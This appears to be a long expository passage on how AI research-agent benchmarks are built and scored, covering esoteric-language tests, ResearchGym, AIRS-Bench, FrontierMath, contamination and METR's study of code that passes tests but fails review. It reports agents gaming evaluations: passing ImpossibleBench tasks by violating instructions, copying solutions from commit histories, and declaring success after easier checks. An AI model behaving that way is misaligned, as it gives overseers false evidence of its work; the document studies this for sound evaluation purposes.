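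The best score in any of these languages was 11.2%, achieved by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98 when it could see error messages and revise its program up to five times. Every model scored zero in Whitespace. Three worked examples in the prompt raised scores by only 0.8 percentage points on average. Examples help more when the new language resembles a known one. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*, a 2025 workshop paper, tested four other languages, including Pyth, whose syntax is close to Python's. Sharma and Chopra report that examples in that study raised accuracy in Pyth from 16.7% to 30.8%.

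The fall from 100% to 11.2% has at least two causes. Models were trained on little code in these languages. GitHub lists 684,596 projects under Python, 2,028 under Brainfuck and 86 under Befunge-98. The languages are also designed to be awkward to use, and a programmer who had just learned Brainfuck would struggle with it too. Scarce training data cannot explain the whole fall, because GPT-5.4 did better in Befunge-98 than in Brainfuck, which has more than 20 times as many projects. It also solved a few problems in Shakespeare, a language written as stage dialogue, and none in Whitespace, although Shakespeare has only 11 projects and Whitespace has 125.

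Results also depend on the tools a model can use. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, by Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, tested agents that could edit files and run code on tasks from the same benchmark, in four of its five languages. *The Metaprogramming Reflex* (2026), a blog post about the study, reports average solve rates of 99.7% for GPT-5.4, 86.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.3% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate the required code, then tested and fixed those programs, instead of writing the unfamiliar language directly.

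When Sharma and colleagues banned this approach, scores dropped sharply. The earlier result for GPT-5.4 is therefore little guide to what it can do with an ordinary working environment, and designers would have been badly wrong to read it as a limit on the model's reasoning. The same tests still separated strong agents from weak ones, and written advice about the Python approach did little to help the weak ones.

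A designer has to decide whether to permit such a workaround. Turning a strange problem into a familiar one is a valuable research skill that mathematicians and physicists use constantly. A task that banned it would measure how well an agent writes awkward code by hand, which few research projects require. If the task permits it, the agent does much of its work in a familiar language, so the task tests adaptation to a new domain less directly than its design suggests.

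### Separating recall from the burden of invention

An agent may score lower on an invented task than on a familiar one because recall inflated its familiar score, in which case the lower score is the better measure of its ability. The score can also fall because the agent has to learn new rules, keep them in mind and sometimes suppress contrary habits, as it must with CL-bench's altered definitions. The lower score then underestimates the agent's ability, because the invented task adds a difficulty that most real projects do not have.

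Human participants can help to separate these explanations. Suppose agents score 80 on familiar problems and 50 on invented ones of the same underlying difficulty, while people score 70 and 60. The agents lose 30 points and the people lose 10. If the invention costs both groups about the same, then

(80 − 50) − (70 − 60) = 20

points of the fall are specific to agents. The other 10 are roughly what anyone would lose by working in an unfamiliar setting. Without the human scores, an evaluator might blame recall for all 30.

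Recall is only one possible reason for the 20-point drop. A long rulebook might be harder for a model than for a person, as the effect of input length in CL-bench suggests. People also benefit from having seen familiar problems before, so subtracting their drop in score removes some of the effect of memory along with the difficulty of an invented setting. A simple question about the rules, like the one in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, would show whether the agents had understood the setting. Running both versions with and without tools would show how much of the drop comes from the working environment.

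The subtraction also becomes unreliable when scores are close to the maximum. In EsoLang-Bench, the best models solved every problem in Python. Some of them might have solved much harder problems too, so the measured drop in score could understate the true one. A designer who wants this comparison needs familiar problems that agents and people sometimes fail to solve.

Dou and colleagues explain that they have no human scores for CL-bench because the experts who wrote the material cannot take the test fairly and other people may lack the background to follow it. They suggest giving beginners in the field the same material and a fixed time to study it. For an invented machine learning task, the natural participants would be researchers who know the methods but have never seen the domain.

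### Toy problems in real research

Researchers often invent problems in real research too. Toy problems take little time and compute, and they isolate one ability at a time. If a new network design cannot copy a symbol from earlier in a sequence, a researcher can find this out in minutes with a toy problem, without training a large language model and guessing at the cause of its mistakes. An agent that builds a toy dataset is therefore not necessarily avoiding the real problem. Agents in shadow evaluations have also chosen synthetic data when free to design their own experiments.

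In *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (2024), Michael Poli and colleagues tested how well such problems predict performance on real text. They used small synthetic tasks, such as recalling and compressing sequences of symbols, to choose among designs for language models, then trained more than 500 language models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Designs that did better on the synthetic tasks also tended to predict real text better when each model was the best size for its computing budget. A researcher could therefore use the small tasks to discard weak designs before training large models.

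Zeyuan Allen-Zhu makes a stronger case for synthetic tests in *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.1* (2025). He argues that random variation often dominates comparisons of designs at the scale most universities can afford, around 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens. Synthetic tasks that each test one ability, such as following a long chain of reasoning, show differences between designs more clearly. He used these tasks to develop Canon layers, small additions to a network that mix information between neighbouring tokens. In the synthetic tests, Canon layers roughly doubled the depth of reasoning a model could handle and brought some weak designs level with stronger ones.

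Allen-Zhu also tested the layers in ordinary language model training at university scale and reports that they helped there too. But he argues that results at that scale are noisy, so this test can only loosely confirm the synthetic findings. The evidence from Poli and colleagues is broader because they compared many designs over a wide range of model sizes, though even their largest models were small by commercial standards.

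Both studies support using toy problems to compare network designs. An evaluator needs separate evidence that agents which do well on an invented research task also do well on real research. A test that predicts which design will learn best from text may not predict which agent will notice a bad dataset.

These researchers also chose their own toy problems. They decided which abilities mattered, built tasks that isolated them, and used a great deal of computing to test whether the results carried over. An agent that receives a finished toy problem does none of this. Its score measures only the work done after someone has found a good simplification, and finding one can be the most original part of the project.

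### When an invented task is a fair stand-in

An evaluator can fairly use an invented task in place of real work under four conditions.

1. The evaluator makes a claim only about skills that the task requires. The compiler task can support a claim about building software from a complete specification, but not one about choosing research questions.
2. The same agents come out in a similar order on the invented task and on a sample of the real work. The sample has to include agents of clearly different ability, because a few similar agents could change places by chance.
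3. The evaluator has measured the burden of invention, with human participants if possible, or at least with a check that agents understand the rules. Agents should also have the tools that they would have on a real project.
4. The decisions that clean data remove are either unimportant in the real work or covered by another test. Label errors may matter little to someone who writes faster training code, but they can determine the result for someone who studies medical images.

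The second condition is the hardest to meet, because it requires scores on real research, which invented tasks were supposed to make unnecessary. An evaluator could collect those scores once, for a small set of agents, and then use the invented task alone for later agents. The evaluator would need to repeat the comparison as agents improve, because the esoteric-language results show that a new way of working can quickly change what a score means.

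## Building a task around a solution known to exist

Task makers who invent a problem can work out the best possible score because they wrote the rules that generate the data. Those who take a problem from real research rarely know that limit. Most of them choose a problem that researchers have already solved and hide the solution from the agent.

### Why makers want a reference solution

A reference solution proves that the task can be done. Without one, an evaluator who sees every agent fail can't tell whether the agents are weak or the task is impossible.

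A known solution also provides a scale for scoring. An accuracy of 80% may be excellent on one dataset and poor on another, so evaluators usually normalize raw results against a baseline, a reference solution or both before comparing them across tasks.

Task makers can also use the known solution to find bugs. If it doesn't get the expected score when they run it through the grader, the data, the software or the grader is faulty. The Tencent team's rule that a reference solution must earn full marks is one such check.

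When a researcher starts a real project, nobody can tell them whether the idea will work or how large an improvement to expect. A bad result may come from the idea or from a bug.

### From 1,387 papers to five tasks

ResearchGym shows how task makers turn a finished paper back into an open question. Garikaparthi and colleagues began with 1,387 papers that four major 2025 conferences had selected as orals, spotlights or highlights. GPT-5 read each paper and recorded details such as whether its evaluation was objective, whether its code was public and how much GPU memory it needed. The researchers checked 100 of these records by hand. They then dropped papers that had no experiments, lacked public code or data, or needed more than 24 GB of GPU memory.

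The researchers assessed the remaining 90 papers themselves. They kept five that had objective scoring, left room for different ideas and needed only short experiments.

The benchmark's creators removed each paper's method from the code, then wrote a task description with a results table that had blanks for the agent's method. To test each task, they put the original method back and confirmed that it reproduced the published scores with small deviations. They also checked that the starting code ran and contained no hint of the method. The five tasks divide into 39 sub-tasks, usually the datasets or settings used to test the original method, and each task has one primary sub-task.

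The filters kept fewer than 0.4% of the papers, and the papers in the original pool were already successes. A project whose central idea fails rarely becomes a conference paper, and hardly ever an award-winning one. The task makers also started from a known solution, whereas a researcher picks a question and then finds out whether it has an answer. An agent that recognises this kind of task can infer that some method beats the baseline on the given measure and runs on a single modest GPU.

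Putting the method back does not prove that an agent could have developed it in the time allowed. In the task on splitting materials science text, the reference solution reaches the final score with a model trained on thousands of documents that the original authors had already collected. The agents had 12 hours and $10 of model fees, and they always wrote text-matching rules instead.

### How GPT-5 did

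GPT-5 attempted each task three times. One of the 15 runs beat the strongest baseline on the primary sub-task, and the runs produced valid results for an average of 26.5% of the sub-tasks. Garikaparthi and colleagues then gave the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10, but the outcomes did not improve.

The winning run was on the time series task, where it also beat the published method overall. The task's main measure of explanation quality has two versions. On the first, the run scored 0.589, against 0.463 for the published method and 0.448 for the baseline. On the second, it scored 0.525, below the published method's 0.602 and the baseline's 0.573. Averaging the ratios of the run's scores to the published method's puts the run 7% ahead. The success on the first version is real, but a reviewer would want to know why the run scored below both the published method and the baseline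 on the second.

### What a hint added

The tasks already guarantee that a solution exists. In the hint experiment, GPT-5 also learned which approach works, from a short description of the withheld idea. The table gives scores on the primary sub-tasks as a ratio to the authors' result.

| Task | Average of three runs without the hint | One run with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | 0.40 | 0.89 |
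| Splitting materials science text | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Searching images and text | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Explaining time series predictions | 0.64 | No valid result |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.14 | 0.02 |

Garikaparthi and colleagues base their view that execution is the bigger problem partly on continual learning, where they compare the one run that had the hint with the best of three runs that did not. A single run should be compared with a typical run instead. Compared that way, the run with the hint scored higher on three tasks and lower on two.

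The biggest gain was on the materials science task, where the best run without the hint scored 0.49 and the other two scored zero. The task's main score averages two datasets, and no run without the hint finished both. If the best of those runs got zero for the dataset it missed, its average of about 42 implies about 84 on the other. The run with the hint scored 76 and 68. The hint may therefore have helped the agent finish more of the task without giving it a better method. With only one hinted run per task, chance could also explain the whole pattern.

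*MLRC-Bench* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar test with eight trials per task. It turned seven past competitions from machine learning conferences into tasks and scored agents on a scale where the baseline gets 0 and the best human entry gets 100. When GPT-4o was given ideas from leading competitors' reports and recent papers, its average fell from 5.4 to 3.5. The fall came from one task, rainfall prediction, where the score dropped from 47.5 to 12.3. On the other six, the average rose from −1.6 to 2.1. Human ideas also raised the chance that at least one of several trials would close 5% of the gap to the best human entry.

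In both experiments, agents that knew a workable idea still mostly fell well short of the people who first had it. Knowing only that a solution exists is a much weaker clue, so it probably helped these agents little. It could help a stronger agent far more, because that agent could make use of the time it saved by not doubting that the task can be solved.

### When to give up

A guarantee that the task is feasible removes the decision about when to stop. Suppose a researcher thinks an approach is feasible with probability *q*, and that each attempt at a feasible approach succeeds with probability *p*. An infeasible approach never succeeds. After *n* failures, the probability that the approach is feasible is

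*q*(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> / (*q*(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> + 1 − *q*).

The numerator is the probability that the approach is feasible but failed *n* times. The denominator is that probability plus the probability that the approach was never feasible.

If *q* is 1, the fraction stays at 1 no matter how many attempts fail. If *q* is 0.2 and *p* is 0.3, the researcher's belief falls to 0.15 after one failure, 0.11 after two and 0.08 after three.

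These beliefs lead to different decisions. Suppose a success is worth 20 times the cost of an attempt. With *q* at 0.2, the first attempt has a 6% chance of success, so its expected value is 1.2 times its cost and the researcher should make it. After one failure, the chance falls to about 4.5% and the expected value to 0.9 times the cost, so the researcher should stop. With *q* at 1, every attempt has a 30% chance of success and an expected value of six times its cost, so the researcher should continue after any number of failures.

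A reference solution fixes *q* at 1 for the task, but not for the approach an agent picks. ResearchGym's agents still had to decide when to abandon a weak approach, and they often did this badly. In the reinforcement learning run with the hint, the agent wrote that "results will improve as long jobs continue", but its final score was about a fiftieth of the baseline's. Garikaparthi and colleagues report that agents tended to blame poor results on settings or training time and seldom questioned the approach. The tasks therefore test whether an agent can switch methods, but not whether it can recognise that a question is not worth more time.

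ResearchGym's scoring adds to this problem. It gives no credit for unspent budget, so an agent loses nothing by continuing with a task it thinks is hopeless.

The formula assumes that the researcher knows *p* and that attempts are independent, and real researchers can be badly wrong about both. *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes such a case. An AI system settled a conjecture from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson, who had tried several times and failed. The conjecture was part of FrontierMath: Open Problems, Epoch AI's set of open mathematics problems. If *p* is 0.05, three failures lower a belief of 0.20 only to 0.18, so the sensible choice may be to continue. Agents can also err by declaring a workable approach hopeless.

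### One result on two scales

ResearchGym's normalized score is the agent's result divided by the authors'. On the continual learning task, GPT-5's best run reached 80.42% accuracy, the baseline 86.75% and the authors' method 88.01%. The ratio is

80.42 / 88.01 ≈ 0.91,

which sounds as if the agent had nearly matched the authors. MLRC-Bench uses the share of the gap between baseline and reference that the agent closes. On the same figures, this is

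(80.42 − 86.75) / (88.01 − 86.75) ≈ −5.0.

The agent fell five times as far below the baseline as the authors rose above it.

The ratio is hard to interpret because the baselines already score close to 1. On ResearchGym's published figures, an agent that resubmitted the baselines unchanged would average about 0.95 across the five tasks. GPT-5 averaged 0.39, or 0.76 counting only the best of its three runs on each task. On most tasks it made no progress beyond the baseline, though 0.76 alone could suggest that it had made three quarters of the authors' progress.

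The share of the gap avoids this mistake but is unstable when the gap is small. The authors' accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.31 points, and raising or lowering the accuracy by that amount changes the agent's share to −4.0 or −6.7. For the winning time series run, the share is 9.4 on one version of the measure and −1.7 on the other.

A very low score on one task can also distort an average. In MLRC-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored −94.7 on a task about making a model forget part of its training data. Its average on the other six tasks was 9.7, close to the 9.9 of the leading model, Google's gemini-exp-1206. Including the seventh task lowered Claude's average to −5.2, the lowest of the five models.

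An evaluator who wants to know whether an agent improved on existing methods should first look at the raw difference from the baseline. For continual learning, the sign of that difference is enough to tell, and it does not depend on the choice of scale.

### References that an agent can beat

Task makers can also score agents against the best result anyone has achieved so far, without claiming that it is the best possible. MLRC-Bench uses the top competition entries this way. Zhang and colleagues report that the leading agent closed 9.3% of the gap to those entries on average. An agent that beat every human entry would score above 100.

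*AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) builds its tasks around published records. It takes 20 tasks from 17 machine learning papers and gives agents the problem, the data and the measure of success, but no baseline code or information about the record. Each of the 14 agents tested had 24 hours on one GPU and at least ten runs per task.

Their scale measures how far a result *s* is from a perfect score *s*<sub>opt</sub>:

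*φ*(*s*) = −log<sub>10</sub> |*s* − *s*<sub>opt</sub>|.

On this measure, going from 90% to 99% accuracy counts as much as going from 99% to 99.9%, because both remove nine tenths of the remaining error. The normalized score is then

(*φ*(agent) − *φ*(worst)) / (*φ*(record) − *φ*(worst)),

where "worst" is the lowest score that any run achieved on the task. A run that matches the record gets 1, and a better one gets more.

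The table shows the continual learning result on all three scales. The AIRS-Bench score uses the authors' result as the record and an assumed accuracy of 10% for the worst run.

| Scale | GPT-5's best run | Baseline | Authors' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio to the authors' result (ResearchGym) | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Share of the gap closed (MLRC-Bench) | −5.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Distance from a perfect score (AIRS-Bench) | 0.76 | 0.95 | 1 |

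An agent's AIRS-Bench score depends on which other agents are tested. If the worst run had reached 50%, GPT-5's unchanged result would score 0.66 instead of 0.76. Adding a very weak agent can therefore raise the other agents' scores.

At least one run beat the published record on four of the 20 tasks. How impressive this is depends on the record. On a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, the record was 85%, set by a 2020 paper, and an agent reached 88% by training a different language model in the ordinary way. On a test of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the record was 90.5%, set by a single model trained in the ordinary way, and an agent reached 93.1% by combining two models. On a forecasting task, the record was set by a general model that had not been trained on that dataset, while the agent trained its own model on it.

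These results are useful, but they don't show that the agents outdid a determined human effort. Lupidi and colleagues checked each record against its paper and looked for better ones, but they note that the best published results are harder than ever to track. Someone who builds a task around a record knows that it was reached, but often not how hard others have tried to beat it.

An agent that falls short of the record has failed to achieve what someone else achieved, perhaps with more time or computing. Lupidi and colleagues suspect that more of both would have helped on some tasks. Trying to beat the record is much closer to real research, because a better solution is not guaranteed to exist, and an agent that only matches the record may have reached the limit of what the data allow.

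The drawback of building a task around a solution known to exist is weaker protection from contamination, because records and winning entries are usually public. To limit contamination, Zhang and colleagues rely partly on competitors not having released their code. They think GPT-4o did well on rainfall prediction because similar solutions were easy to find online.

### Problems that nobody has solved

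Using a problem without a known solution removes the guarantee that a solution exists, and it also keeps the complete answer out of the training data. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* takes this approach in mathematics, with 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. Most come from Paul Erdős, a 20th-century mathematician famous for posing problems. An agent has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a program can check, so the makers can score an answer that nobody has seen before.

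A task that accepts either a proof or a disproof can be solved even if the conjecture is false. But FrontierMath: Open Problems asks for concrete objects, such as a graph with certain properties, and its makers estimate that 10–40% of its problems have no solution. Bugs in the checking programs are also harder to find without reference solutions. In July 2026, the makers removed two problems because these programs might have missed correct answers. Running a known solution through them could have exposed the fault at the start.

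Each of five AI models got one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. In further attempts, often with larger budgets, Astra solved three more. It solved two of these in only one of three attempts each. An agent with a one-in-three chance per attempt would fail three times in a row about 30% of the time, so a few failures are weak evidence that it can't solve a problem.

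Failure could mean that the agent lacks the ability, that the budget was too small or that no one can yet find the proof. It could also mean that the agent had the right argument but could not write it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an 18-page AI proof of another Erdős problem that took 1.2 million lines to express in Lean.

Even these tasks do not test whether an agent knows when to stop. All 66 of Astra's unsuccessful attempts in the main test continued until the money ran out, and the scoring gave it no reason to stop earlier.

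Machine learning has no close equivalent of a disproof. A researcher can show that one method fails under certain conditions, but can seldom show that every method would fail. A program can therefore verify that an agent has beaten a baseline, but it can't verify an agent's conclusion that no method could beat it.

### Tasks made impossible on purpose

Makers can be certain that a task has no solution if they design it to have none. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. They told agents to follow the instructions and to stop if the tests were wrong. An agent could pass only by violating the instructions, so the ideal score was zero.

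GPT-5 passed 54% of one set of impossible tasks from real software projects. When Zhong and colleagues added a way to flag a faulty task and end the run, GPT-5's pass rate fell to 9%. The rate for o3, an earlier OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Some agents therefore continue with a hopeless task partly because they have no proper way to leave it.

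An agent should fail an impossible task, but failing does not prove good judgment, since the agent may have tried to get around the instructions and failed. These tasks are also easier to recognise as impossible than most dead ends in research, because anyone who reads the test and its instructions can see that they contradict each other. A researcher usually has to infer from a series of disappointing experiments that an idea won't work.

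A designer could use an invented domain to test that harder judgment. In the invented symbol stream with random errors, no predictor can be right more than about 90.6% of the time. The designer could ask for 88% accuracy in some versions of the task and 93% in others, without telling the agent the error rate. The agent would earn points for reaching a feasible target or stopping early on an infeasible one, and lose points for each hour it used. The designer would need both kinds of target, because an agent that always gave up immediately would get a perfect score on the infeasible ones.

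## Sealing the environment and scoring automatically

Once task makers have a problem and something to score against, they must package the task so that an agent can start immediately and a program can score the result. A typical package has installed software, a short codebase, a stated goal, a single metric and a grader that the agent may call at any time. Each of these removes a difficulty that researchers face in real projects, and very little of this packaging is needed to prevent contamination.

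### What the package removes

Research code depends on particular versions of libraries, compilers and GPU drivers, so it often fails on a new machine. Most benchmarks install everything in advance. *ResearchEnvBench* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) measured how much work this saves by giving four agents 44 machine learning repositories and a machine with GPU drivers but no deep learning software. The agents got the software to detect a GPU for 80–93% of the repositories, but the repositories' own programs ran on a GPU in only 42–49% of cases. In one repository, two agents installed a computer vision library without its compiled extension, so the library loaded normally but training crashed as soon as it started.

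Those agents used models from 2025, and some later results are much better. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 39 tasks, each of which required reproducing a result from a published paper. The agents got the paper's code and data but no instructions for setting up or running them. The best agent solved every task, and the next four, including one that used GPT-5.3-Codex, each solved 97.4%.

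The same model scored only 51% on *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), where agents had to get 51 pieces of research software running on a bare machine within 10 to 60 minutes. Some of these tasks needed GPU drivers or a custom operating system kernel, whereas Nadgir and colleagues took their papers from a site where the code already runs in a prepared environment. The two studies also used different scaffolds, which can change scores greatly. In the Nadgir study, GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% with one scaffold and 51.3% with another. How much an installed environment helps therefore depends on the code and the scaffold, and it will probably help less as agents improve.

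An agent can read all of a short codebase and rely on most of it being relevant. Someone who joins an existing research project may instead inherit thousands of lines of undocumented code, including parts that no longer do anything, and has to find out which parts affect the results.

A stated goal removes disputes about what the project is for. Two researchers can agree that a model should be more robust and still disagree about which failures count. *RealSWE* (2026) tested a milder version of this problem by rewriting existing programming tasks in the usually casual style of developers' real requests to coding agents. Agents solved 6.4 percentage points fewer tasks on average when the tasks were rewritten this way. Each task still had a correct behaviour that tests could check, so a disputed research goal would probably cause agents more trouble.

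With a single metric, the agent also doesn't have to weigh one aim against another. A researcher may accept slightly lower accuracy for a method that trains in half the time or is easier to explain, but an agent scored only on accuracy has no reason to consider training time or ease of explanation.

The callable grader replaces feedback that is often slow or misleading. In a real project, an experiment may take weeks, and a good result may come from a bug. The agents in *DeployBench* had no grader and had to decide when the software was working. In 102 of their 181 failures they stopped voluntarily, often after running a check that was easier than the paper's experiment or different from it. If a grader had turned all 102 into successes, the average success rate across the five models would have risen from 29% to 69%. The real gain would be smaller, because some agents would have learned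 that they had failed but been unable to fix the problem.

Agents can also be too pessimistic. When Nadgir and colleagues asked five agents how confident they were in their answers, their average confidence was 32%, although 93% of the attempts were correct. The agents were no better than chance at telling their correct answers from their wrong ones.

If a callable grader's scores are noisy, an agent can get a winning score by luck. Suppose an agent tries 50 equally good methods and the scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.31 points, as the original paper's results do on ResearchGym's continual learning task. The best of the 50 would beat the average by about 0.7 points through luck, which is more than half of the 1.26 points separating the baseline from the published method on that task. Such luck is one reason a winning score can fail to transfer to other data.

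### What contamination-proofing requires

| Part of the package | Difficulty it removes | Needed to keep the solution out? | Main reason to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed software | Broken environments | Only when the agent has no network access | Every run starts from the same state |
| Short codebase | Undocumented code | No, but it is easier to search for traces of the solution | Cheaper runs |
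| Stated goal | Disputed goals | No | A program needs a fixed target |
| Single metric | Trade-offs between aims | No | Simple comparison of agents |
| Callable grader | Slow or misleading feedback | No | Less wasted computing |

To keep an agent from finding the solution, task makers need to restrict its network access, remove traces of the solution from the files, and store the reference solution and test answers where the agent can't read them. Removing the traces is easy to get wrong. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro because some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

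Most of the packaging is therefore there to limit cost and make runs repeatable, and an evaluator could leave parts of it out without causing contamination. To measure the effect of each part, an evaluator could run the full task and five versions that each omit one part, then score all six with the same hidden program. Detecting a difference of 0.2 on a ResearchGym task takes 63 runs per version, so the comparison would take 378 runs, or about $3,780 in model fees per task.

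### Code that passes the tests and fails review

Programming offers the best evidence on what an automatic score misses. In March 2026, METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, published a study of code that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks, each based on a problem reported in an open-source project. The agent changes the project's code, and automated tests check whether the change works. METR wanted to know whether the projects' maintainers would accept the changes that pass.

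Four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest, reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 of the benchmark's tasks. Five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 wrote the changes. METR did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each one.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human developers that the projects had merged years earlier. They accepted only 68% of these, which shows how much such judgments vary. METR therefore divided the acceptance rates for AI-written changes by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would have an adjusted score of 50%.

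After this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automatic score, compared with 34.9 points without it. Across the three projects, the adjusted gap ranged from 18.3 points in scikit-learn to 43.1 in pytest.

METR's standard error of 2.7 points understates the uncertainty in the adjusted gap because it leaves out the uncertainty in the human baseline. With only 47 human-written changes in the sample, the true acceptance rate for such changes could plausibly be from about 55% to 81%. METR's averages imply that about 58% of the AI-written changes passed the tests and about 23% also passed review. The adjusted gap would be about 16 points with the lowest plausible baseline and 30 with the highest, which is substantial either way.

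Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection:

- The code was poor, for example because it was too long or ignored the project's conventions.
- The change broke other code in the project.
- The change did not correctly fix the reported problem, although it had passed the tests.

The last two show that the gap comes not only from differences in taste. The mix of reasons varied by model. METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing changes failed to fix the problem.

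METR also expressed the gap in terms of time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a task takes a human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and about 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. These estimates are rough because most tasks in the benchmark take a similar amount of time.

METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each agent had only one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises. Many of the 47 human changes had probably already been revised this way, so the maintainers were comparing finished work with first drafts. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style.

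The study covers one benchmark and one scaffold, and its newest model dates from September 2025. The reviews were also somewhat artificial because the maintainers lacked their usual automatic checks. They may have recognised human-written changes from their own projects, and if this made them more generous to those changes, the true baseline is lower and the gap smaller. But METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

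METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) found the same pattern on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human developers' tests in 38% of its runs, but when METR's staff reviewed 15 of its submissions, they judged that none could be merged as it stood. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, and METR estimated that fixing those four would take 26 minutes each on average, about a third of the time the original work took. The comparison had two weaknesses that the later study corrected: the reviewers were not maintainers of the projects, and they did not judge human-written changes in the same way to set a baseline.

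Newer models may still have trouble with review standards. Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent, paid maintainers of 36 projects to write tasks and acceptance criteria. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. In one task, the model had to send every warning through a new logging function. It used the function for the first line of longer warnings and the old method for the rest. The output was correct, but longer warnings would be split up if someone later changed where the function sends its messages.

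FrontierCode has no human baseline, so its scores don't show how much worse the model is than a good programmer. Cognition also deliberately picked the hardest tasks. The results support METR's finding that working code can fail review, but give little evidence of whether the gap is growing or shrinking.

All of this evidence comes from software work, so applying it to research is an inference. The general point still applies, since a method can raise a benchmark score and fail review because the comparison was unfair or nobody can explain the gain. But the 24.2-point gap can't be assumed for research, because reviewers there have different concerns. Maintainers care about tidy code because they may have to live with it for years, while researchers often throw their code away after the paper. Research reviewers also check things that maintainers seldom ask about, such as whether the result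 is new. The gap for research tasks could therefore be smaller or much larger.

### Why gradable tasks resemble training tasks

Automatic scoring may also inflate scores because of how developers train models. Thomas Kwa, a main author of METR's original paper on time horizons, argued this in a January 2026 note for METR. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour behind the higher scores more likely. Kwa points out that "anything automatically gradable can be an RL environment", meaning a setting for this kind of training.

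If so, an automatic score will overstate real ability unless the task is more realistic than the developers' own training tasks. Kwa considers such tasks hard to build, because the developers have every reason to make their training tasks realistic too. He describes METR's tasks as self-contained and mostly well defined, with little need for prior knowledge of a codebase. They also lack much of what METR calls messiness, such as unclear goals and irreversible mistakes.

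The usual protections against contamination do not address this problem. A model that has never seen the task, its solution or a close relative of either may still have practised on thousands of other tasks in the same format. It would have learned to look for the metric, run the grader early and keep whatever raises the score. These habits are also useful in real research, but only after someone has set up the measurement.

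Developers build training tasks of this kind. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes how agents turn existing features in code repositories into new, automatically scored programming tasks. The developers check the tests for low coverage and overly strict requirements, the same faults that evaluators look for in benchmarks. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) uses a model to generate machine learning research tasks from public datasets and then trains other models on successful attempts.

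Research tasks are harder to use this way because each attempt may involve training a model. A thousand attempts at a task that takes 12 hours on one GPU would use 12,000 GPU-hours. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made attempts more than 13 times faster by giving each task only 50 to 200 training examples. Developers who use such methods will train mostly on short tasks, so an evaluation task that takes a day probably resembles the training tasks less than one that takes ten minutes.

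These papers show that the training Kwa describes is possible and that some developers do it. They don't show that it makes gradable tasks misleading, because practice on them may also improve a model's work on other tasks, much as human researchers learn partly from exercises with known answers.

The results of METR's merge study fit Kwa's argument, but they have other explanations. A model not trained on tests might also have written untidy code if it got one attempt and no review. The automatic score rose about 9.6 points a year faster than the maintainers' acceptance rate, as expected if Kwa is right. However, that estimate is imprecise, and the difference is no longer statistically significant among only the models that led the field at release. The drop in *RealSWE* is equally ambiguous. Agents may do worse on casual requests because these look unlike their training tasks, or because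 casual requests leave out information that anyone would need.

A developer could test Kwa's argument by comparing a model before and after this training phase. Both versions would attempt new gradable research tasks and research projects that experts judge without knowing which version did the work. Suppose the earlier version scores 30 on the gradable tasks and 20 on the projects. If the later version scores 60 and 25, most of the improvement is specific to gradable tasks, as the argument implies. If it scores 60 and 50, the training has improved research ability more generally, and the gradable score is a fair sign of that improvement.

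The result would need updating as graders change. FrontierCode uses models to judge some aspects of code quality, and METR suggested in 2025 that such judgments could also serve as training rewards. If developers train models on maintainers' standards, the gap between tests and review should shrink for code. Evaluators would then have to judge research on whatever model graders still can't assess reliably.

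### Faults in tasks from real projects

One response to Kwa's argument is to take tasks from real projects, where nobody designed the work for an AI system. Such tasks are often faulty. For example, in July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark from Scale AI, were broken.

SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks taken from the histories of real projects. The best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI recommended the benchmark in February 2026 as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, which it also considered faulty.

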